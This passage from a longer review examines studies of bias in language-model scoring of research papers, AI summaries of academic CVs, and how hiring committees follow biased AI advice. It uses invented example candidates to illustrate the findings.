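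Articles with longer abstracts scored higher in all 26 fields, and the difference was statistically significant in 23. The 2024 version of the study attributed this mainly to better articles having longer abstracts. In the accepted version of *Research evaluation with ChatGPT*, Thelwall and Kurt (2025) still regard that as the main reason but add that ChatGPT also gives somewhat higher scores when it has more text. A journal's word limit for abstracts could therefore slightly lower its articles' scores. Year, country and abstract length together explained only about 12% of the variation in scores within a field.

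Kousha and Thelwall compared the complexity of 99,277 REF abstracts with ChatGPT scores averaged across GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini. Their main measure of complexity was the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which uses sentence length and syllables per word to estimate how many years of US schooling a reader needs. More complex abstracts got significantly higher ChatGPT scores in 23 of 34 fields, but were associated with significantly higher departmental averages in only nine.

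The proxy might explain that contrast, since averages weaken correlations. But Kousha and Thelwall also had individual scores for 500 articles in each of six health and life science fields. In clinical medicine, grade level had a correlation of 0.33 with ChatGPT's scores and 0.12 with the human scores. In public health, the figures were 0.22 and 0.04. The human scores were Thelwall's own estimates of the REF grade, so this compares ChatGPT with one information scientist rather than a panel of doctors.

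Abstract length was less consistently related to scores in this sample. Longer abstracts tended to get higher ChatGPT scores in 22 fields and lower scores in seven, including clinical medicine, where journals often impose a strict format and word limit.

None of this shows that complex prose causes high scores. A paper about immunohistochemistry will contain longer words than one about nursing care, however clearly it is written, so topic could explain some of the association between complexity and scores. The accepted version of the study, *Which abstract stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026), is also more cautious about the departmental comparison. Researchers could settle whether complexity raises scores by rewriting the same abstracts in plainer and more difficult language and comparing the results. If it does, authors could improve their scores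 by making their abstracts harder to read.

### When the model can see who wrote the paper

A committee member who gives a chatbot a candidate's CV or an ordinary PDF of a paper also gives it the candidate's name and university. Researchers can isolate the effect of this information more cleanly than the effect of topic or style, because they can change the listed name and university without changing the rest of the paper.

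The largest experiment, *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026), collected 402,500 responses from GPT-4o mini. It used ten recent papers from the journal *PNAS*, 40 invented authors and four real US universities. Each prestigious university was paired with a less prestigious one in the same state, Harvard with Bridgewater State and Stanford with California State University, Stanislaus. The model played an editor and then a specialist reviewer, scoring each paper's quality out of 100 and deciding whether to reject it.

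Papers from the less prestigious universities got quality scores about 1.0% lower from the editor and 0.6% lower from the reviewer. The reviewer's rejection rate rose from 6.7% to 7.2%, a barely significant difference. The editor's penalty was 0.5% in the physical sciences, 1.1% in the biological sciences and 1.7% in the social sciences. The average effects of gender and race were 0.3% or less on every measure.

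Gender mattered more in combination with prestige. The gap between women's and men's rejection rates was 1.6 percentage points less favourable to women at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford. This difference remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Measuring only the average effect of gender would not have revealed it.

A 1% penalty can change a paper's rank because LLM scores bunch together. If 20 papers had scores evenly spaced from 2.9 to 3.1, a 1% penalty, or about 0.03 points, would move a paper down by about three places. The penalty may also be larger for weaker work, because Howell and colleagues used ten papers that a leading journal had already accepted, few of which were close to rejection.

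*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 252 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, attributing each paper to eight highly ranked institutions and eight lower-ranked ones. All nine models favoured the higher-ranked group, but most comparisons were ties. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite had the largest gap. On accepted papers, it gave the higher score to the highly ranked institution in 25.2% of comparisons and to the lower-ranked one in 7.4%. One of its reviews included the comment that an affiliation with the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints".

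Adding an author's institution can change whether a model accepts a paper. Macharla Vasu and colleagues set each model's pass mark using the scores it gave papers without author details. Adding a highly ranked institution turned 16.7% of Gemini's rejections into acceptances, compared with 10.3% for a lower-ranked one. Part of this difference may be due to country, because the lower-ranked group included universities in Ethiopia, Nigeria, Vietnam and Zimbabwe, and the researchers chose authors' names to match.

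The ties also hide a preference. Before a model gives a score, it assigns a probability to each possible one. If it puts 60% on a 6 and 40% on a 7, it will report 6, but the expected score, which is the average weighted by probability, is 6.4. Ministral 8B favoured the highly ranked institution in only 4.3% of comparisons on accepted papers when reported scores were used, but in 68.6% when expected scores were used. Averaging repeated runs improves agreement with experts, but it also brings a score closer to the expected one, so it could make a preference for famous universities show up in the scores.

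Three of the experiments that varied institutions along with gender or the origin of names used GPT-4o mini, so readers can compare these effects within one model. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, 2026), the source of the last row, asked models to score invented candidates out of 10.

| Experiment | Effect of institution | Effect of gender | Effect of race or name origin |
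|---|---|---|---|
| Howell and colleagues | Editor's score 1.0% lower for less prestigious universities | 0.3% or less | 0.3% or less |
| Macharla Vasu and colleagues, accepted papers | Highly ranked institution ahead in 15.3% of comparisons, lower-ranked in 6.2% | Woman ahead in 10.0%, man in 7.8%, when both were at MIT | Not tested |
| Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache | MIT 0.22 points ahead of the University of Guayaquil | Not tested | 0.05 points at most, not significant |

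Institution matters more than gender or race in each of them. Among other models, Mistral Small tended to favour women in Macharla Vasu and colleagues' tests, while Llama 3.1 8B's reported scores tended to favour men. A plausible explanation for the larger effect of institution is that developers train models not to discriminate by gender or race but have paid less attention to universities. If so, a model could pass a test that only swapped names and still mark down everyone from a little-known university.

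Famous authors also have an advantage. Pataranutaporn and colleagues attributed 330 economics papers to leading economists, to people with randomly generated names and to universities of varying prestige. GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 27B and LLaMA 3.3 70B rated papers higher under the names of top male economists than with no name, but the fourth model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, did not. According to Kousha and Thelwall, the same three models also rated the top men above the top women, but this may partly reflect how famous the individuals are.

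### A CV alongside the paper

A hiring file describes a candidate's career, and those details can affect how a language model scores the candidate's papers. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues described a paper's author as having either 100 publications at top venues or none, every model tended to favour the longer record. GPT-4o mini, Mistral Small and QwQ 32B scored the same paper higher with the longer record in over 40% of comparisons. Most models also preferred a senior researcher to an undergraduate.

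This would be a particular problem in hiring, because a committee might treat Duarte's publication count and the LLM's scores for her papers as separate evidence. If the model had seen her CV, the scores would partly reflect the count, and the nine works missing from her record could lower both.

In *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, Sajeva and Merialdo (2026) had Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet score 500 abstracts from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, including grammar. They submitted each abstract once with only its author's name, once with an impressive invented CV and once with a weak invented CV. In a separate test, they submitted 1,000 abstracts with and without a famous researcher's name.

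Weak CVs lowered scores more consistently than impressive CVs or famous names raised them, partly because many abstracts already had the maximum score and could only go down. To account for this, Sajeva and Merialdo looked for increases among the lowest-scoring abstracts and decreases among the highest-scoring ones, but almost any change to the prompt will tend to pull extreme scores towards the middle. A neutral CV would have shown how much of the change came from adding text of any kind.

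Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache varied the candidate's university, country and journal in scenarios that included recruiting a research scientist and assessing scholarship and loan applications. Across four models, candidates from MIT scored 0.30 points higher out of 10 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.42) than otherwise identical candidates from the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador. A second experiment separated prestige from country by adding a prestigious Mexican university and a little-known American one. Prestige added 0.19 points and being in the US added 0.13. In the recruitment scenarios alone, the two effects were about equal, at 0.16 for prestige and 0.19 for being in the US.

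The journal mattered far more. A candidate who had published in *Nature* scored 1.94 points more than one who had published in an obscure open-access journal. Getting a paper into *Nature* is some evidence of its quality, so not all of that difference is bias, whereas the experiment gave no reason to think that the MIT candidate was better. Leyva-Vázquez edits the obscure journal, and the contrast with *Nature* is about as extreme as possible, so the figure is a poor guide to differences between ordinary journals.

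Most of the models in these experiments are old. Much of the evidence comes from GPT-4o mini, which dates from 2024. The newest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also favoured MIT over Guayaquil by 0.30 points. Later models may be no less biased. Sajeva and Merialdo found the least bias in the smallest model they tested, perhaps because larger ones learn more about famous people and places.

### What hiding names and adjusting scores can do

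Removing names, affiliations and CVs from a model's input should remove the effects of prestige, fame and career stage, provided that the model can't infer who wrote the paper. But GPT-4o mini correctly identified who wrote six of Howell and colleagues' ten papers until the researchers changed the titles and abstracts.

Hiding names does not hide topic, method or style, because these are part of the text the model scores. Kousha and Thelwall found a gender gap even with names hidden.

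Thelwall and Kurt recommend normalising scores for differences between fields and years by dividing each article's score by the average for its field and year, as is done with citations. If one of Duarte's articles scored 3.05 and the average were 2.90, its normalised score would be 1.05. A biochemist's article that scored 3.20, where the average was 3.15, would have a normalised score of only 1.02.

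The averages have to come from the same model, prompt and type of input as the candidate's score, because changing any of them can change the whole scale. A university would probably have to score a sample of articles from each field and year itself. The ratios will cluster around 1, so a percentile within the sample may be easier for a committee to interpret. Thelwall and Kurt advise checking separately for papers with unusually short abstracts.

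As with citations, normalising by field does not remove differences within a field. If the model gives survey research lower scores, an education researcher who relies on surveys will still be at a disadvantage. The gender gap would largely remain too, because Kousha and Thelwall measured it by ranking articles only against others in the same field.

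## How language models summarise a candidate

A score reduces a paper or a person to a number. An AI summary involves more choices, because 100 words can't cover most of 22 works and a career. The model chooses which facts to include, how to order them and how to describe them, and each choice can help or hurt a candidate even when every sentence is true.

Four kinds of fault are worth keeping apart:

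- **Omission:** the model leaves out something important, such as Duarte's parental leave.
- **Invention:** the model writes something that the file doesn't support, such as that Duarte advised a government ministry.
- **Evaluative wording:** the model describes correct facts in flattering or dismissive terms. The same 13 papers could be "an impressive output" or "a modest output".
- **Outside knowledge:** the model adds something it learned about a famous person in training, which is not in the file.

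A committee member can catch invented claims by checking the summary against the CV. Catching omissions means reading the whole CV, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. Details that the model adds from its training data are a problem even though they may well be true. If it adds a prize that one candidate left off the CV, the committee judges that candidate on more information than the others.

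*OmniReview* (2026), which describes software for recommending peer reviewers, warns that its LLM summaries of the titles and abstracts of scholars' papers may omit details of their expertise or add unsupported interpretations.

### One record, two accurate summaries

Rosa Zamora, the invented neuroscientist, has published ten papers since 2016, each with five authors, and is the last author on all of them. Eight are about sleep and memory. She has had 27 different co-authors. A model could write either of these summaries:

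A. "Zamora leads a sustained research programme on sleep and memory. She is senior author of ten papers, eight of them on this subject."

B. "Zamora is a productive collaborator. Since 2016 she has published ten papers with 27 co-authors, mostly on sleep and memory."

| Words | Does the record support them? |
|---|---|
| "ten papers", "27 co-authors", "since 2016" | Yes, anyone can count them |
| "eight of them on this subject", "mostly on sleep and memory" | Yes, from the titles and abstracts |
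| "senior author" | Yes, because the last author in neuroscience is usually the senior one |
| "leads" | Partly. Her position suggests it, but the record doesn't show what she did |
| "sustained research programme" | Partly. Eight related papers suggest a programme, but they could also be separate projects |
| "collaborator" | Yes, but it is true of anyone with a co-author |
| "productive" | No. That requires a comparison with other people at her career stage |

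Summary B contains no false statements, but it omits that she was last author on every paper, which is the best evidence in the record that she runs a group. If a model tended to write summaries like A about men and summaries like B about women with the same record, checking the facts would not reveal the bias.

### What profiles written from publications leave out

The closest study to academic hiring is *Scalable Scientific Interest Profiling Using Large Language Models*, which tested software that writes researchers' profiles from PubMed. It used GPT-4o mini to profile 595 medical faculty at Columbia University, and compared 167 of the profiles with the faculty members' descriptions on their own web pages. One version of the software used the subject terms attached to each paper. The other grouped the abstracts by topic, summarised each group and then summarised the summaries. Both used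 only papers from the past decade, so a professor's best-known work could be missing from the input.

The researchers' own descriptions contained 192 distinct concepts that never appeared in the machine-written profiles. The study takes this as evidence that people are better at abstracting from their work, whereas the model tends to repeat its input. Some of the missing concepts may also refer to current or planned projects, which a list of publications would not show. Giving the model a candidate's own statement would fill that gap.

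One of the study's examples shows how accurate inputs can produce a misleading profile. The Weng Lab works on clinical research informatics and describes its work as including methods for improving the eligibility criteria of COVID-19 trials. The model wrote from the subject terms that the researcher "mainly focused on" the behavioural and psychological mechanisms of COVID-19 and other viral infections. A committee hiring in informatics might stop considering the researcher after reading that summary.

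The prompt partly caused this mistake. It gave the model the health-related terms separately and told it to begin with "This researcher mainly focused on", so the model had to present diseases as the main focus of someone who builds software. The version based on abstracts did better on this example, but it listed ten topics side by side and gave breast reconstruction and dermatology about as much space as the lab's central work.

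Four senior members of the research team rated the profiles of 18 researchers. They rated the self-written profiles higher than the machine-written ones on every quality, including factual accuracy. Of the two machine-written versions, they preferred the one based on subject terms in about 68% of cases, and 93% of its readability ratings were favourable. The high readability ratings are a little worrying because, as the Weng example shows, a profile can read very well and still describe the wrong job.

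Current models can process far more text at once than GPT-4o mini, so they should need to summarise summaries less often. A badly worded prompt could still mislead them.

### What models remember about researchers

The studies in this part asked models to name researchers from memory or, in some cases, using web search. None gave a model a candidate's file. The answers show which researchers the models have information about, and so whose summaries could include information that isn't in the file.

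Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, asked six models for lists of physicists three times a day for a month. They compared the people named with everyone who had published in American Physical Society journals, inferring gender and ethnicity from names. Physicists based in the US made up 30% of that population but, in every task, more than half of the people the models named. Relative to the same population, the models also overrepresented men and White scholars and underrepresented Asian scholars. Most of the people they named had above-average publication and citation counts.

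When Barolo and colleagues asked for researchers similar to a little-known physicist, however, the models tended to suggest people whose names implied the same gender or ethnicity. This suggests that when a model has no information about someone's work, it may rely on the name.

In a sequel with the same main title, *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026) tested 22 models on the same tasks. The answers became less accurate when they asked for only women, but stayed accurate when they asked for only men. This may be partly because there are fewer women in physics to name, but a model that recalls women less well would also invent more about them. Letting Google's Gemini models search the web made the answers more reliable but worsened the gender balance. Espín-Noboa and Méndez also describe an earlier test in which GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 were more likely to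 recognise scientists with more citations.

The wording of the request also affects the lists a model produces. A third study, *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Sanchez-Guzman, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026), found that prompts set in South Africa produced less factual lists. Prompts set in Japan produced very factual lists, but the people on them were similar to each other and highly productive.

When a model can't recall a fact, it may make one up. *Remembering Unequally* (2025) asked models to list researchers' co-authors. One answer gave five names as an example of what a search might return, followed by advice to check them. A committee member would probably notice that warning in a chatbot's reply, but software that inserts a summary into a candidate's file could easily cut it off.

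*Who Gets Recommended?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the one contrary result. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and GLM (a Chinese model) for 50 important papers and 50 important scholars in each of four areas of computer science, and found no evidence that the models disproportionately recommended male, White or developed-country authors.

I would expect the two results to differ, because the comparison groups do.

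Barolo and colleagues compared the models' choices with all published physicists, whereas Tian and colleagues used a list of leading scholars that they had compiled from citation counts and their own judgement. If that list is mostly male and Western, a model that reproduces it will look unbiased. The test also had little data, since only 15% of ChatGPT's recommended papers and 20% of Claude's matched the reference list. The finding on citations is unclear too, because the abstract reports that the models favoured highly cited papers, but the results section reports lower average citations than in the reference list.

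The most likely problem for a hiring committee is uneven detail across candidates. A model summarising Duarte's file will probably have no other information about her, while its summary of a famous rival may include a prize, a well-known theory or an old controversy that was not in the rival's file.

### Wording that changes with the name

*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a name changes how a model describes someone. The researchers built 1,073 artificial résumés from the US Department of Labor's standard job descriptions, most of them in five versions with different tasks, and paired them with real job adverts. Each résumé appeared under eight names suggesting a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman. Four models (GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 9B) summarised every version twice, producing 982,656 summaries.

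Each summary had four sentences. The first three had to report facts from the résumé, and the fourth explained how the applicant's experience fitted the job. The prompt required the models to use "they" and leave out sensitive attributes. Almost all the summaries omitted the applicant's first name, and none included a surname or a gendered pronoun. When a summary omitted the name, the name could influence readers only through its effect on the wording.

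The factual sentences barely changed with the name on the résumé. Their average length differed between the groups by less than one word, and the average positivity of their language by less than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. A fact-checking model rated most of them as supported by the résumé whichever name was on it, although support was weaker for the third sentence than for the first.

The evaluative sentence was less stable. Nghiem and colleagues measured its subjectivity and its "agency", meaning how far it presents the applicant as someone who takes charge. In one example, Llama summarised the same résumé for a chief executive's job under two names. Under an Asian woman's name, the sentence mentioned "the ability to direct staff" and scored 0.08 for agency, while under a Black man's name it mentioned "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability" and scored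 0.90. Most readers would struggle to call either version unfair, and the gap between the scores may reflect the scoring software as much as the sentences.

A model can also change its wording when nothing in the file has changed, so the researchers needed a baseline. They ran each name twice, measured the difference between the two runs, and set a threshold that only the largest 5% of these differences exceeded. They then counted how often changing the name produced a difference above that threshold. Chance variation alone would produce one about 5% of the time. GPT-4o mini stayed close to that rate. The other three models were well above it, and pairs that included Hispanic or Asian names were often among the most affected.

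Comparing average scores can miss the effect of a candidate's name on individual scores. Suppose a model scores 100 candidates from 1 to 10, each under two names. Under the second name, five scores rise by two points, five fall by two points and ninety stay the same. The average difference is zero, so a test of averages would show no effect, even though the name changed the scores of ten candidates.

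Nghiem and colleagues found something similar when they had two models score applicants' fit for the job. The table shows how often the eight versions of one application received scores at least two points apart when the scores were based on summaries written by Gemma.

| What the scoring model read | GPT-4o mini as scorer | Gemma as scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Evaluative sentence only | 14.0% | 20.6% |
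| Whole summary | 5.9% | 8.3% |

When the models scored the résumés directly, some racial groups consistently scored higher than others. When GPT-4o mini read only the evaluative sentences, that pattern disappeared, but individual scores became much less stable. Comparing group averages alone would not have revealed this instability.

The study also calculated how often changing the name would move an applicant across a pass mark. If k of an application's eight versions pass, k(8 − k) of the 28 possible pairs of versions have different outcomes. With two passes, that is 12 pairs, or 43%. Across all applications, with a pass mark of 6, the average share was 9–10% for the evaluative sentence alone and 4.4% for the whole summary.

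When the scorer also read the three factual sentences (last row of the table), its scores were about as stable as when it read the résumé, except among the tenth of applications in which agency varied most. Of these, 15.2% had scores at least two points apart when the scorer read the whole summary, compared with 7.2% when it read the résumé.

Names seem to be only part of the reason that summaries change. Among applications whose summaries changed a lot after a change of name, between 72% and 88% also had a large change when the model ran again with the same name. Some applications are easy to describe in several ways, and a new name increases the variation. No group is consistently worse off, but the variation is hard to justify to an applicant who gets a weaker description.

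### Race, gender and the older reference-letter studies

*Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that summaries differed more often by race than by gender. The researchers gave résumés names associated with Black or White men or women, and in some cases added extracurricular activities to match. Six models summarised the résumés, and the researchers compared the summaries on reading ease, reading time, positivity, subjectivity and regard for the applicant. They also checked, with the help of human resources staff, whether these measures reflected real preferences.

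The figures of up to 20% for race and 3% for gender are shares of statistical tests, each checking whether the average summary differed between two groups. A figure of 20% means that one test in five found a difference. It doesn't measure how large the difference was or how many applicants it affected. Seshadri and colleagues misinterpret this figure when they write that, in the worst case, 20% of the remaining candidates would appear in a less favourable light.

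The study found much larger effects at an earlier stage, when software ranks résumés against a job advert. Changing the name pushed an average of 46% of the top five résumés out of the top five. But swapping one name for another from the same demographic group had a similar effect, and one system dropped 73% of its top five when the researchers replaced line breaks with spaces. As with the evaluative sentences, much of the apparent effect of race and gender comes from the systems' sensitivity to almost any change in the text.

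Concern about gendered wording goes back to reference letters. Nghiem and colleagues cite *"Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model"* (Wan and colleagues, 2023) and a 2024 study by Kaplan and colleagues as evidence that LLMs framed women and men differently in letters they wrote. The newer work on summaries has not found a comparable gender gap. This may be because a model can choose what to praise in a letter, while a summary has to follow a résumé. Developers may also have reduced the most obvious stereotypes since 2023.

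All this evidence on names comes from ordinary résumés or letters and may not carry over to academic records. The résumés that Seshadri and colleagues used as examples came largely from people in technology and academia, but the ones they tested covered 22 professions. An academic CV has more specific facts for a model to report, which might leave less room for loose description. In most of Nghiem and colleagues' tests, large shifts in wording were less likely when résumés were longer or matched the job more closely.

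Other differences could make the problem worse. Résumés with more career entries were more prone to large shifts in every test, and many academics have held several short posts in a row. A summary of a record with 200 publications must also leave out much more than a summary of a résumé with four tasks per job. Academic files also name universities and journals, which influenced LLM scores and might influence the wording of summaries too.

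### When the model prefers its own prose

Candidates write part of the file themselves, often with an LLM's help, and models tend to favour text that they wrote, which is called self-preference. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) measured this in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, using 2,245 human-written résumés from before LLMs were common. They removed the short summary paragraph at the top of each résumé and had several models write a replacement from the rest. A model then chose between its own paragraph and the human one, without seeing anything else.

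Xu and colleagues measured bias as the share of pairs in which a model chose its own text minus the share in which it chose the human's. After adjusting for features such as length, tone and clarity of style, they put the bias of the five larger models at 67% to 82%. GPT-4o's was 82%, which means it would choose its own version in about 91 of 100 comparable pairs. For the two smallest models with a clear preference, the bias was only 28% and 12%.

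Statistical adjustment can't capture everything that makes a paragraph good, so the researchers also asked 18 people to judge a sample. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3 70B still tended to choose their own paragraph over a human-written one that people thought was better.

Much of what is called "self-preference" could be a preference for the way LLMs write in general. When the models compared their own text with another LLM's, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own by only 12% to 15.5%, LLaMA showed little preference, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's text.

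Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Five applicants each appeared twice, once with their own paragraph and once with one written by the evaluating model, and the model chose four of the ten versions. The versions with the model's paragraph were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. The advantage could be smaller in practice, because real applicants don't compete against copies of themselves and many rivals will have used an LLM too.

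Simple changes reduced the bias without removing it. Telling GPT-4o to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text lowered its measured bias from 82% to 61%. Taking a majority vote among GPT-4o and two small models lowered it to 30%.

These results also come from ordinary résumés, and half of the original paragraphs had 50 words or fewer. A research statement is several pages long and contains ideas that a model can assess, which may reduce the effect of style. But the preference usually persisted, though more weakly, when the model had only polished a human's paragraph, which is how many academics use LLMs.

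Suppose Duarte writes her own statement in her second language and a rival has an LLM polish his. If the university's model scores the statements or uses them in its summaries, he may gain an advantage unrelated to sociology. If the university also bans candidates from using AI to write their statements, that advantage would go to those who break the rule.

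## How committees judge with and without AI

Vendors such as Hirezon answer worries about biased software by promising that people will make the final decision. That protects candidates only if those people notice the software's mistakes and correct them. The choice of comparison also matters, because committees can be biased without AI.

### Following biased advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how far people follow biased recommendations. They recruited 575 people in the US through a website for research volunteers, and 528 provided usable data. Participants read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three candidates for interview. Four of the candidates were men with similar qualifications, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The résumés signalled race or ethnicity through names and membership of student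 and cultural groups. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him.

Participants did this once without advice, then three times with recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers wrote the recommendations but presented them as an AI's. For moderate bias, they copied the rates at which three real language models preferred White candidates in a screening test, or reversed those rates. For severe bias, they recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

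Choosing three of the four qualified candidates always produces a majority from one group. The table compares how often the advice favoured White candidates with the study's model-based estimates of how often participants chose a White majority.

| Advice | Advice, high-status jobs | Participants | Advice, low-status jobs | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
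| Moderately favours White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Severely favours White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Moderately favours the other group | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severely favours the other group | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

When the bias was moderate, participants' choices didn't differ significantly from the advice. They resisted severe bias a little but still followed it most of the time.

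This result may exaggerate how easily a professor would be swayed. The candidates were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the advice, and using it to break a tie is fairly reasonable. Professors also know their field and usually have more than four minutes. But the last few candidates on an academic shortlist are often close too, and the committee still has to choose between them.

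Little reduced the effect. Participants who thought the recommendations were poor still largely followed them. For high-status jobs, advice severely biased against White candidates made these participants 44.6% less likely to choose a White majority than when they had no advice. Participants who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4% on average when the severe bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49.3% when it ran against them. People may be better at spotting a bias they have heard of, so they may miss a less familiar one, such as a bias against researchers who publish book chapters.

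Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing, which measured how quickly they linked racial groups with high or low status. Employers use similar tests in bias training. Wilson and colleagues report that taking the test first raised the selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype by about 13%, but none of the direct comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant. The significant result concerned the order of the tasks and the status of the job, not the AI's advice, so it doesn't show that the test made anyone less willing to follow the AI. Neither hiring experience nor familiarity with AI in hiring helped predict participants' choices.

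### Recruiters with a list they could ignore

Real recruiters don't always follow the software's recommendations. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job site, where recruiters search a database of CVs and contact promising people. Since 2023, software has shown recruiters a list of 100 recommended candidates before they search. They can use the list or skip it. The site hides candidates' names, photos and gender from recruiters.

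The researchers divided women's chance of selection by men's, so 1 means equal chances.

| How candidates were selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|
| Top of the AI's list, if recruiters had contacted everyone on it | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the list and then searched | 0.85 |

The AI alone produced the least balanced selection, possibly because it was trained on data from when recruiters could see names and photos. Recruiters who used the AI's list chose more evenly from it than the AI's ranking would have (0.79), and more evenly still when they then searched for themselves (0.88).

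The gap between 0.81 and 0.85 is weak evidence for Kaya and Bogers' conclusion that people and AI are fairer together. The gap is small, and recruiters decided for themselves when to use the list, often based on the industry or how hard the job was to fill. The AI's own top recommendations were also slightly more balanced for the jobs where recruiters used the list (0.71) than across all jobs (0.70), so part of the gap may come from the mix of jobs. The ratios also compare women and men across the whole database rather than among people qualified for each job, so a ratio below 1 shows a group difference but not necessarily a bias.

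I think these recruiters did better than the participants in the American experiment mainly because they contacted about 23 people per job on average. They could accept the AI's suggestions and still add others, which a committee with one post to fill can't do.

Experienced committee members may also rely too much on AI. Kaya and Bogers cite a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had high-quality AI, a pattern he called "falling asleep at the wheel". If AI summaries are right about the first 20 candidates, a professor could become less likely to check the summary of the 21st.

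### Reading a summary instead of the file

Those studies tested recommendations, but an AI summary can influence a committee without recommending anyone. The best evidence for this comes from outside hiring. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which people saw mock search results with or without an AI summary generated only from the headlines and snippets on the same page. The summaries influenced readers' attitudes even though they added no information, so emphasis alone can apparently make a difference. People spent about as long reading with a summary as without one. If a summary of Duarte's file opened with her two-year gap, a committee might see the whole file differently, even if every member went on to read it.

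AI can also give evaluators new information. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, ran two experiments with reports from interviews conducted by an AI. In one, they randomly decided which recruiters saw the reports. Across the two experiments, candidates shortlisted with the help of an AI interview were 17.5 to 20 percentage points more likely to pass a later interview with a person who didn't know how they had been shortlisted. The study did not measure bias, and its estimates are imprecise (the standard errors were 8.5 and 11.8 points). One of the authors works at micro1, a recruiting firm.

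The reports helped most with junior candidates, whose résumés contain the least information. An AI summary of an academic CV, by contrast, removes most of the information from a detailed file.

### What committees do without AI

The evidence on how gender affects academic hiring is mixed. In *Science faculty's subtle gender biases favor male students* (2012), Moss-Racusin and colleagues asked 127 science professors to assess the same application for a laboratory manager job, with either a man's or a woman's name on it. Professors who saw the man's name rated the applicant as more competent and hireable, and offered a higher salary, than those who saw the woman's name. Female professors were as biased as male ones.

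Williams and Ceci found the reverse in *National hiring experiments reveal 2:1 faculty preference for women on STEM tenure track* (2015). They asked 873 professors to choose between invented candidates for an assistant professorship, and the professors preferred women to equally qualified men by about two to one. Male economists showed no clear preference. Most professors read a short narrative about each candidate instead of a CV.

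Both results could be right. The applicant for laboratory manager had a decent but ambiguous record, while the candidates for the professorship were outstanding. Bias may have more influence when the evidence leaves room for doubt. Professors who compare a man and a woman side by side may also guess what the researchers are studying and answer accordingly.

Ceci, Kahn and Williams reviewed two decades of research in *Exploring Gender Bias in Six Key Domains of Academic Science* (2023). They concluded that women had an advantage in hiring for tenure-track posts, but that teaching ratings were biased against them and they were paid somewhat less than men. The review covers academic science, mostly in the US, and reports averages, so women could easily be at a disadvantage in some departments.

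*Gender bias in academic recruitment* (Abramo, D'Angelo and Rosati, 2016) analysed 287 competitions for associate professorships announced in Italy in 2008, almost all in the sciences. Each committee had five full professors. Among the 1,979 assistant professors in the main analysis, 23.2% of the women and 24.2% of the men won.

The researchers then looked for candidates who lost to people with notably weaker research records, and for winners who had benefited from favouritism. Women were less common than men among the apparent victims, and the beneficiaries showed no gender difference. Connections mattered for both men and women. Years spent at the same university as the committee members and being the same gender as the committee's president counted more for men. Having a full professor with the same surname at the university counted more for women.

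In earlier work on the same competitions, the team found that the best predictor of success was how long a candidate had worked at the president's university, not merit. Software would not have to be very good to improve on these decisions, because in almost half the competitions the people selected went on to publish less than the median for their field.

However, Abramo and colleagues measured merit by research productivity. If women get less credit for their work, as Ross and colleagues found with authorship, a productivity measure will understate their merit and hide some of the bias against them.

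Adding women to committees doesn't reliably reduce bias against female candidates. Abramo and colleagues cite one Italian study in which women were less likely to win promotion from all-male committees, a gap that disappeared when the committee was mixed. In another, each additional woman on the committee lowered female candidates' success rate by two percentage points.

The evidence on race is more consistent for Black and Hispanic academics in the US. In *Underrepresented minority faculty in the USA face a double standard in promotion and tenure decisions* (2024), Masters-Waage and colleagues examined decisions about 1,571 faculty at five universities. Black and Hispanic faculty received 7% more negative votes and were 44% less likely to win a unanimous vote. Committees also judged a below-average h-index more harshly when the candidate was Black or Hispanic.

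That last finding suggests that software errors and human bias can make each other worse. Missing papers lowered Duarte's h-index from 10 to 8. If a similar drop took a candidate from just above the average to just below it, the same database error could lose a Black candidate more votes than a White one. Correcting the record would help with both problems, at least for candidates whose corrected h-index is above the average.

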